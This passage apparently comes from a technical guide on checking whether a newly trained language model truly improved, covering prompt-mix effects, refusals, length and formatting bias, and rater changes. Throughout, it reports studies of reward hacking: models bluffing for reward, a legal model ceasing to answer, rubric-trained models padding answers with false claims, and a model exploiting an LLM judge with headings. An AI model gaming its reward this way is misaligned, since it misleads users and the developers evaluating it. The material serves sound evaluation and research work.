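Pang and colleagues then increased the penalty for wrong answers on questions that people found hard to check. A correct answer still earned 1, but the penalty for a wrong one grew with the share of people who had misjudged the claim. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on elusive questions rose to 65.1%, compared with 56.8% when the reward depended only on correctness, and its overall accuracy also rose slightly. In a blinded test, people spotted this model's errors more readily than the starting model's.

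The experiments differ in where the reward came from and how the researchers established the truth.

| Study | Reward used | Measure of truth | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, *RLHS* | Preferences of a simulated shopper | Whether the purchase met the requirement, and its price | A model supplied the training feedback, and people did not test the model from before training |
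| Liang and colleagues, *Machine Bullshit* | The same simulated preferences | The product's specification | The largest effects came from one narrow task |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Predicted change in a person's opinion | Accuracy ratings from a model with web search | The models had instructions to persuade |
| Wei and colleagues | Change in a simulated juror's belief | A fixed list of evidence | The same model played the juror and identified the inventions |
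| Li and Ng | Correct final answers, for the models with reinforcement learning | Three hallucination tests | The models differed in other ways, and OpenAI's pair showed the opposite result |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Payment for an unchecked verdict or a successful checked attempt | Problems with known answers | The models were small and the reward had a deliberate flaw |
| Pang and colleagues | Correct answers about images | Reference answers | Volunteers rated difficulty on prepared claims, not on the model's own answers |

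## Did the model answer the same questions?

A model's average reward can rise even if none of its answers improve. The newer evaluation might contain more prompts that tend to get high scores, or the model might decline questions it used to get wrong.

Suppose a developer evaluates its current chat model on equal numbers of factual questions and requests for advice. Months later, it evaluates the candidate, the newly trained model it may release, on a fresh sample of prompts, 70% of which are requests for advice.

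| | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on factual questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Reward on requests for advice | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Share of prompts that are factual | 50% | 30% |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The candidate does worse on both kinds of prompt, yet its average is higher. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Separating the prompts from the answers

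The developer can split the change in the average into an effect of the prompt mix (the proportions of the different kinds of prompt) and an effect of the answers:

mix effect = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × old score

answer effect = sum over categories of new share × (new score − old score)

The two effects always add up to the total change. In the example they are

mix effect = (0.3 − 0.5) × 0.40 + (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.80 = +0.08

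answer effect = 0.3 × (0.38 − 0.40) + 0.7 × (0.78 − 0.80) = −0.02

The new prompts alone would have raised the average from 0.60 to 0.68. The candidate's worse answers brought it back down to 0.66.

The answer effect depends on which shares the developer uses as weights. Suppose the reward had instead risen by 0.10 on factual questions and fallen by 0.05 on advice. The answer effect would be +0.025 with the old 50/50 shares but −0.005 with the new ones. Both figures are correct, because the candidate would earn a higher average reward on the old mix of requests and a slightly lower one on the new mix. A developer should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results, preferably to match what people ask the released model.

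The split is also only as good as the categories. If the new factual questions are easier than the old ones, the reward on factual questions can rise even if the model is no better at answering them, and the formula will count that rise as an answer effect. Finer categories reduce this problem, and using identical prompts for both models removes it.

### Rewards on different prompts are not comparable

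Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, so the table doesn't show that the model is better at advice (0.80) than at facts (0.40). If we add 0.6 to the score of every answer to a factual question, the reward model's predictions stay the same, but the average for facts rises to 1.00, above the average for advice.

| | Original scores | 0.6 added on factual questions |
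|---|---|---|
| Current model's average | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Candidate's average | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Total change | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Mix effect | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Answer effect | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Two reward models can therefore match on every comparison while the average score rises under one and falls under the other. Only the answer effect is the same in both columns, because the extra 0.6 cancels when we subtract one model's score from the other's on the same kind of prompt.

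The difference between two rewards on the same prompt also gives a predicted preference rate. If the candidate's answer scores 0.02 lower than the current model's, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the candidate's answer 49.5% of the time. The candidate in the example is therefore only slightly worse, and the developer would need many prompts to distinguish the difference from chance.

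Some training methods, such as GRPO, cancel these differences between prompts. *Better Call Reward*, the study of a legal reasoning model, uses GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples several answers and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, so anything that raises all their scores equally has no effect on the update. But a chart of average reward during training usually shows the scores before this subtraction, so the curve can rise just because recent batches contained more high-scoring prompts.

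Replacing the reward model also makes scores hard to compare. To compare different reward models, Gao and colleagues shifted each one's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero. This removes an offset that is the same for every prompt, but not offsets that vary by prompt. A developer that has updated its reward model should rescore both language models' answers with a single version.

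### Freezing the comparison

The developer can have the current model and the candidate answer the same fixed set of prompts under the same settings. The developer then scores every answer with one frozen reward model, subtracts the current model's score from the candidate's on each prompt, and averages the differences within each prompt category.

The calculation should include every prompt, even those where a model crashed or ran out of time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, does this in a test that asks questions about long documents. Each model attempts 100 tasks five times, and the company always divides the total score by 500, counting errors and missing attempts as zero, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Otherwise a model that failed on the hardest documents could gain from leaving them out.

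Even a fixed set of questions eventually needs replacing, because models come to answer most of them correctly or train on those that have become public. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge with version 1.1. It removed 600 published questions and others that had become too easy. It also corrected some questions and added new ones. The total fell from 6,000 to 3,000. Most models scored lower on the new version, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes to the new questions, not to any decline in the models.

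The change could easily mislead someone who compares scores across versions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists GPT-6 Astra with 44 points and Claude Fable 5.1 with 43 on the original test, and Fable 5.1 with 46 on version 1.1. Comparing that 46 with Astra's old 44 would put Fable ahead, although Astra led when both answered the same questions. A developer who has to replace its prompts should run both the current model and the candidate on the new set.

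### When refusals change the denominator

Even if the developer asks both models the same 1,000 factual questions, the models may not answer the same ones, because either can refuse.

| | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 720 | 510 |
| Wrong | 180 | 90 |
| Declined | 100 | 400 |
| Errors among attempted answers | 20% | 15% |

The candidate gives half as many wrong answers as the current model, and a smaller share of its answers are wrong. It also gives 210 fewer right answers. The developer has to compare the models question by question to see what changed. Suppose the candidate declined every question that the current model declined, plus 300 more.

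| | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 questions that both attempted | 528 right, 72 wrong | 510 right, 90 wrong |
| 300 questions that only the current model attempted | 192 right, 108 wrong | Declined |
| 100 questions that both declined | Declined | Declined |

On the 600 questions that both models attempted, the error rate rose from 12% to 15%, or 18 more errors. The candidate avoided 108 errors by declining more questions. If anything, the comparison on these 600 questions is biased in the candidate's favour, because its refusals determined which questions were included.

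Refusals can also change the rater false positive rate. Suppose raters accept half of the current model's 72 errors on the shared questions but only a quarter of its 108 errors on the other 300 questions, where its answers are less coherent. They accept 63 of 180 errors, or 35%. If the model declined those 300 questions and changed nothing else, the rate would rise to 50%, although none of its errors would have become more convincing. Comparing the rates only on questions that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

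### What a wrong answer costs

Whether the candidate's refusals are worth their cost depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is better than refusing only if

p > c / (1 + c)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule in reverse. For answering to be worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty must be t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%.

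The current model scores 720 − 180c and the candidate scores 510 − 90c. The scores are equal when c is about 2.33, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 70%. The candidate is better only if a wrong answer does more than 2.33 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for questions about drug doses but probably not for questions about film release dates.

The last column of the next table shows a hypothetical model that gives the current model's answers but declines the same 400 questions as the candidate.

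| Penalty per wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Current model | Candidate | Current answers, candidate's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 720 | 510 | 528 |
| 1 | 50% | 540 | 420 | 456 |
| 2 | 67% | 360 | 330 | 384 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 150 | 240 |

The imaginary model beats the candidate at every penalty because it makes 18 fewer errors on the questions it answers. With a penalty of 2, it also beats the current model, while the candidate does not. At that penalty, the extra refusals raise the score, but the new errors lower it by more. A developer who looked only at the candidate's total would miss the chance to keep the refusals and fix the errors.

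### Fewer refusals, more reward and more errors

Training can also make a model refuse less. Chen and colleagues found that refusals lowered people's ratings, so a reward model trained on such ratings may score a fluent guess above "I don't know".

Suppose a reward model gives an average of 0.2 to refusals, 0.6 to wrong answers and 0.9 to right ones. The current model declines 100 of 1,000 questions. The candidate attempts all 100, gets 30 right and 70 wrong, and otherwise gives the same answers as before. Its average reward rises by

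(30 × 0.7 + 70 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.049

More than half of this gain comes from wrong answers. Accuracy over all 1,000 questions rises by 3 points, so a developer who tracked only reward and accuracy would see both improve and miss the 70 new errors.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about Kalai and colleagues' paper, gives a real comparison of this kind using SimpleQA, a test of factual questions that each have one right answer.

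| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, the two models score equally when a wrong answer loses 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04. So gpt-5-thinking-mini is preferable if a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good, although a ranking by accuracy would put it second.

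### Why accuracy scores encourage guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep making confident errors partly because most tests give a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer. If the question is a stranger's birthday, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting to not knowing earns nothing. A model that always admitted when it didn't know would therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that guessed.

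Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine marked each answer or requirement as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading guide may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains false claims. They doubt that adding a few tests for false statements would help much, because developers have a reason to build models that guess as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

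The argument about scoring is a simple proof, but it is less certain that scoring causes models' errors. Developers do not usually train on the benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether errors fell. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments provide more direct evidence that models learn to bluff when bluffing earns enough reward. OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that a developer can accept slightly lower accuracy in return for far fewer errors.

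Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and explaining the penalty for a mistake. A single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. If the rule is hidden, a cautious model will do best under a high penalty and a bold model under a low one.

A developer comparing two models could use the same method to separate knowledge from willingness to answer. At a confidence threshold of zero, the developer instructs both models to give their best guess every time, so they should answer almost every question and their accuracy measures their knowledge. If accuracy is the same at zero but differs at 90%, training has changed when the candidate declines to answer, but not its knowledge. The method depends on the models following the instruction. The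 developer can check this by testing whether at least 90% of the answers given at a 90% threshold are correct.

### Answers that are neither attempts nor refusals

Some replies are hard to classify, such as those that hedge, ask what the user meant or answer only part of the question. If graders count hedged errors as refusals, a candidate could halve its apparent error rate by adding "I think" to its guesses.

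Sadi and colleagues found that hedges are also a poor guide to which answers are guesses. When a question lacked a detail needed to answer it, the models stated what they were assuming or noted what was missing in only 27 of the 471 answers they attempted.

Graders should mark a hedged answer as right or wrong according to its content and record the hedge separately. Requests for clarification need their own category because they help only when the question is ambiguous. Developers should write these rules before grading either model, because a small change in what counts as a refusal can look like a change in accuracy.

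### Benchmarks that count refusals separately

Newer benchmarks report refusals separately from errors. SimpleQA was an early example. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before answering, declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggests that reasoning may help a model identify questions it can't answer correctly.

AA-Omniscience has three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, then scales the result to run from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including refusals and partial answers. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of attempted answers that are wrong, but the two can be very different.

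Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the same version of the test.

On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Given its net score of 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. Fable's higher accuracy may reflect greater knowledge or just more attempts. Carbon scores higher than Fable if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

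A lower hallucination rate can be a real improvement. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55%. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. That is roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer per 100 questions, which is better under almost any penalty for wrong answers.

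A low rate can also come from a model that knows very little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%. It declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right, but the rate doesn't measure how many it got right.

In the 1,000-question example, which model is better depends on which of these measures is used. The last row uses the weights from Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability, which gives up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for avoiding hallucinations.

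| Measure | Current model | Candidate | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 51% | Current |
| Net score | 54 | 42 | Current |
| Errors among attempted answers | 20% | 15% | Candidate |
| Hallucination rate | 64% | 18% | Candidate |
| Points towards the overall index | 9.0 | 9.2 | Candidate, slightly |

None of these figures shows that errors rose on the questions both models attempted. A developer should therefore publish the results on those questions, along with the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can apply whatever penalty suits their use.

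### A legal model that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* shows how far refusals can distort a comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and told it to finish each reply with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward depended only on the reply's length and how many citations and legal terms it contained, not on whether the model answered correctly or answered at all.

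The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training. The results below cover 320 questions that the model had not trained on, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong | 128 | 12 |
| No answer | 32 | 285 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

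Accuracy fell by 43 points, almost entirely because the model stopped giving answers. A developer who looked only at attempted answers would think it had become more accurate. That apparent gain is based on only 35 answers, so the true accuracy among attempted answers could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among attempted answers fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the trained model answered only five of them.

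The paper proves that never committing to an answer is an optimal strategy under such a reward if the model can write equally long and formal text whether or not it commits. But the model may not have learned to avoid commitment. The software cut off every reply at 256 tokens, and the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. The average reply grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. Because the answer had to come last, many replies probably reached the limit before the model could write it. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show how much of the loss was due to the cut-off, but the researchers have not yet run this test.

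The experiment used a hand-written reward and a single training run, so it is weak evidence about how often a reward model trained on human preferences would cause the same problem. It does show that a developer needs to distinguish a refusal from a reply that was cut off at the token limit. Asking the model to put its answer at the start would have helped, as would a reward that stopped increasing with length before the token limit.

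Adding a reward for correct answers would also help, but it would have to be large. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the original reward, while the model's replies in the second half of training averaged about 1.0. The researchers estimate that a correct answer would need a bonus of more than about 2 points for a short, correct reply to score as well as a long one that reached no conclusion.

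Penalizing wrong answers in the evaluation would not have exposed the failure. With any penalty above about 1.2, the trained model scores higher than the original because it makes few errors. With a penalty of 2, the original scores −96, the trained model scores −1, and a model that never answered would score 0. A developer who penalizes errors therefore also needs to set a minimum share of questions that the candidate must answer.

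## Did the answers only get longer or better presented?

Suppose a candidate model answers all the same questions as the current model and gets the same ones right, but writes twice as much and adds headings and bullet points. Those changes alone may raise its reward. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a longer answer about a tax rule can include the exception that applies to the person asking, and someone changing a tyre can follow a numbered list more easily than a paragraph. The developer therefore needs to know what the extra text contains, as well as how much it raised the reward.

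A slight preference for length among raters can produce a reward model whose scores closely track length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to questions. Raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Yet when a reward model trained on these comparisons scored eight answers to the same prompt, scores and lengths correlated at 0.72 on average. The reward model had learned little from most of the comparisons, and its most confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to favor the longer answer.

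A reward model that used only length would have to score the longer answer 0.23 higher than the shorter one to predict that 55.7%. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, that gap would lead the optimal policy to multiply the odds of the longer answer by about ten.

### Splitting a reward gain by length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings: WebGPT, Stack (technical questions, with users' votes as the preferences) and RLCD (conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse replies). To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they

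1. grouped the answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands,
2. subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained model's within each band,
3. averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers, and
4. divided the result by the total rise in average reward.

The method resembles the earlier split between prompt mix and answers, but it groups answers by length instead of grouping prompts by kind. The following example is invented and uses two length bands.

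| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with 100–119 tokens | 80% | 20% |
| Share of answers with 200–219 tokens | 20% | 80% |
| Reward in the shorter band | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Reward in the longer band | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Average reward | 0.32 | 0.73 |

The average rises by 0.41, but answers of the same length improve by only 0.05, or 12% of that rise. The other 88% comes from writing more long answers.

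| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain within bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

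The 2% for WebGPT is shaky because few of the trained model's answers were as short as the starting model's, so few length bands contained answers from both. Stack had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the training with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the shares were 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Stack's high share may partly reflect a length limit that its answers had almost reached before training.

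The bands also mix different questions. A starting model that usually writes 100 tokens probably writes 200 only when a question calls for it, but the trained model may write 200 for almost any question. Rewards are not comparable between prompts, so the shares are only rough estimates.

The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores everything except length:

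reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Length-only training on WebGPT used a target of 156 tokens. LLM judges liked the resulting answers about as much as those trained on the learned reward. The judges may favor longer answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training (141 tokens against 118). Training on length, with a KL penalty to discourage repetitive padding, apparently made the answers more descriptive too. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward achieved little beyond what a reward for length could achieve, though the gains may still have had value.

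### Length after 2023

Developers have since worked to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on maths problems, pairing a wrong answer (184 words on average) with a right one that was either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). An older reward model picked the right answer more often when it was padded, but several recent ones picked it less often, so they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Developers therefore have to measure whether a reward model favours long or short answers instead of assuming it favours long ones.

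Length bias has also returned with rubrics, which many developers now use. These are lists of criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified the criteria in 500 rubrics and found that 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, while 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. As they trained a model on such rubrics, its answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

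In the medical experiment, three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This evidence is correlational, so it does not establish that the extra length caused the extra errors.

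*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether shorter answers would solve the problem. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

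Halving the response limit during training made the answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 27.1. The main problem was that the reward added up points for separate criteria, so minor advice could make up for a missed decision. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the same criteria so that a group earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9, still well below the untrained model's. An LLM judge produced all of these scores.

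Penalizing length can make a model sound more confident while becoming less accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a length penalty. The penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the model's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers conclude that the policy made up for the lost reward by sounding more confident. That explains the rise in confidence better than the much larger fall in accuracy, which might also come from having less room to work out an answer. A developer who checked only whether the answers had become shorter would have missed the fall in accuracy.

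For models trained with DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### More words, more errors

Longer answers tend to be slightly less accurate per claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. Factual precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

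A fall of four percentage points matters more than it may seem because a longer answer also makes more claims. The study doesn't report the number of claims at each length, so the table below assumes 12 per 100 words.

| Requested length | Factual precision | Claims (assumed) | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | 12 | 11.3 | 0.7 |
| 200 words | 92.2% | 24 | 22.1 | 1.9 |
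| 500 words | 90.5% | 60 | 54.3 | 5.7 |

As a biography grows from 100 to 500 words, the number of false claims rises more than eightfold. It also gains 43 true claims, so the longer version may still be better for some purposes. But about 10.5% of the 48 added claims are false, almost twice the rate in the short version. A reward that rises with each relevant claim and rarely penalises a false one will favour the long version.

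Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the fall in precision. One was that early mistakes lead to later ones, but when they put a false statement in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. Another was that models make more mistakes after a long stretch of text. But when they had GPT-4o write about the person's career after an earlier section of varying length, the career section's precision stayed close to 92.5%.

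The third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably, fitted better. GPT-4o's precision was 86.0% when it wrote 400 words only about a person's early life or only about their career, and 88.3% when it split the 400 words between the two. If this is the main cause, longer answers should lose the most precision on obscure subjects.

Some of the decline may come from the checking method. It counted a claim as an error if neither a Wikipedia page nor a Google search supported it, and longer biographies probably include more details that are true but hard to find. Its results matched human annotators' judgments on 89% of claims. The length experiments used only one model, so developers should measure the relationship again on their own models.

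### The same answer with headings and bullets

Reward models can also favour bold text and exclamation marks, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). To test whether formatting affects a score, a developer can change only an answer's formatting and grade it again.

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) used this test to investigate a suspicious training run, one of 16 that covered four models and four mixtures of rewards. In that run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer to a reference. After about 400 steps, Qwen3-4B's scores began to climb steeply, even on SimpleQA questions, which it had not trained on.

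At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's SimpleQA answers as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Five repeat gradings gave almost the same result, so inconsistent grading doesn't explain the gap. The model had started to fill its answers with headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections.

Su then had GPT-4o add structure to the answers without changing their claims, and graded them again. A second round used GPT-5 for the rewriting.

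| Answers | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B before training, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| The suspicious run, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| The suspicious run, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Rewriting the answers raised the scores of the starting model and the other trained models in the test by 7 to 17 points. Su argues that the suspicious model gained little because its formatting already suited the judge. Three of the suspicious model's four results fit this explanation, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o rewrote its answers.

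Another possible explanation for the gains is that GPT-4o and GPT-5, which can answer many of the questions correctly, fixed mistakes while adding the headings. The larger gains with GPT-5 would fit this explanation. Su does not report checking whether the rewritten answers contained the reference answer more often than the originals, which would have settled the question. The mismatch between 31.3% and 6.7% does not depend on the rewriting, so it is the stronger evidence that the judge accepted wrong answers.

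The tests used only 150 questions, and the problem appeared in a single run. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and has not seen the problem again in many further runs.

### Style in the scores for reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, using scores from a process reward model as the only reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

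They then had a language model rephrase the trained model's solutions to new problems, keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 once they had rephrased the solutions. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.43

Wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it did not reflect successful reasoning either, since hardly any solutions were correct. The reward model may have scored elaborate steps highly whether or not they led to a correct answer. The Qwen model was also too weak to solve many AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce.

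The 43% would be more precise if the researchers had also rephrased the solutions from before training, because rephrasing can lower a score by itself. That effect is probably small, since in a separate test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores of a larger version of the same reward model by only 0.02 on average. A developer who tested the reward model only on ordinary solutions could therefore have concluded that style hardly mattered, even though training led to wording that did affect the score.

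With a different process reward model, which penalized wrong steps, the policy learned to write only a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no mistakes, so it earned a perfect score, and accuracy fell to zero. Checking for longer answers would not have caught this failure.

### What length-controlled win rates leave out

Some evaluations adjust for length statistically. AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares two models' answers, has a length-controlled version. In simplified form, it fits

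P(candidate preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × length difference)))

where a is the candidate's advantage at equal length and b is the effect of each extra token. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. Style-adjusted rankings, such as Chatbot Arena's, work in much the same way, with extra terms for features like headings, lists and bold text.

Suppose judges prefer the candidate 60% of the time, its answers are always 200 tokens longer, and b is 0.003. A 60% win rate means the terms inside the inner brackets add up to 0.405. The length term is 200 × 0.003 = 0.6, so a is 0.405 − 0.6 = −0.195, which gives a length-controlled win rate of 45%.

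That figure is a useful warning that the judges may have rewarded length. But training made the candidate's answers longer, so adjusting for length also removes any real effect the training had through length. If the extra 200 tokens explain the exception that the user needed, the adjustment hides an improvement. It can also hide harm, because two models that are equally accurate at every length would tie at 50% even if one usually writes 500-word biographies with about six false claims and the other writes 100-word biographies with fewer than one.

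In ordinary data, longer answers often contain more information, so the estimate of b combines the value of that information with any bias towards length itself. If nearly all the candidate's answers are longer than the current model's, the result at equal length is also an extrapolation, because there are few answers of similar length to compare. Singhal and colleagues had a similar problem with their length bands.

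A length correction can look successful overall and still fail on individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that subtracts a fitted length trend from a reward model's scores. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most recent models gave shorter answers higher scores after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that neither length-controlled AlpacaEval nor Chatbot Arena reports whether other features, such as confidence, have changed.

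### Asking for the same length and swapping the style

A developer can get more direct evidence by controlling the length of the answers. It should first compare the two models at their usual lengths, since that is what users will receive, then ask both for the same length, such as about 150 words, and check that they comply. Repeating the same-length comparison at about 400 words helps, because a model trained to write long answers may do unusually badly when it has to be brief.

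| At usual lengths | At the same length | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate scores higher | Candidate scores higher | The gain does not depend on longer answers |
| Candidate scores higher | No difference | The gain came from length, and the developer should check whether the extra claims are true and useful |
| Candidate scores higher | Candidate scores lower | The extra length conceals a decline |
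| No difference | Candidate scores higher | The candidate's usual length cancels out an improvement |

The developer should make these comparisons separately for reward and for accuracy. If the candidate has a higher reward at both lengths but more of its claims are false, length does not explain the result and the problem is more serious.

To separate style from content, the developer can rewrite each model's answers in the other model's style. The rewards below are invented.

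| | Current model's style | Candidate's style |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's content | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Candidate's content | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The candidate's reward is 0.19 higher. Changing only the style raises the reward by about 0.20, and changing only the content lowers it by 0.01 or 0.02, so the whole gain comes from presentation. If the gain had come from the content instead, the developer could rule out formatting as the cause but would still need to check the facts.

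The same language model should rewrite all four sets of answers, including those that keep their original style, so that any effect of rewriting is the same for each set. The developer should then list the claims in each answer before and after rewriting and discard any pair in which a claim has changed. Without this check, a rewriter that corrects mistakes would make good formatting look more valuable than it is.

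A gain from style can still be worth keeping. If people find the right instruction faster in a numbered list, the candidate has become more useful, though not more accurate. The developer can test this by timing people as they use both versions of an answer. The developer can also add a known error to both versions to see whether the new style makes mistakes harder to notice.

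## Did the raters change?

Suppose raters approved 62% of the current model's answers in spring and 70% of the candidate's in autumn. The prompts, refusals and answer lengths match, but the developer has changed its *rater cohort*, meaning the people who judge the answers and the instructions, pay and time limits they work under. The new cohort could account for some or all of the 8-point rise.

To find out, the developer has the new raters judge the same answers from the current model that the old raters judged, without knowing which model wrote them. The new raters approve 69%. Because the answers are the same, 7 of the 8 points come from the change in raters and 1 comes from the change in model.

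New raters may approve more answers because they recognize more of the correct ones, miss more errors, or both. Suppose 60 of every 100 answers from the current model are correct.

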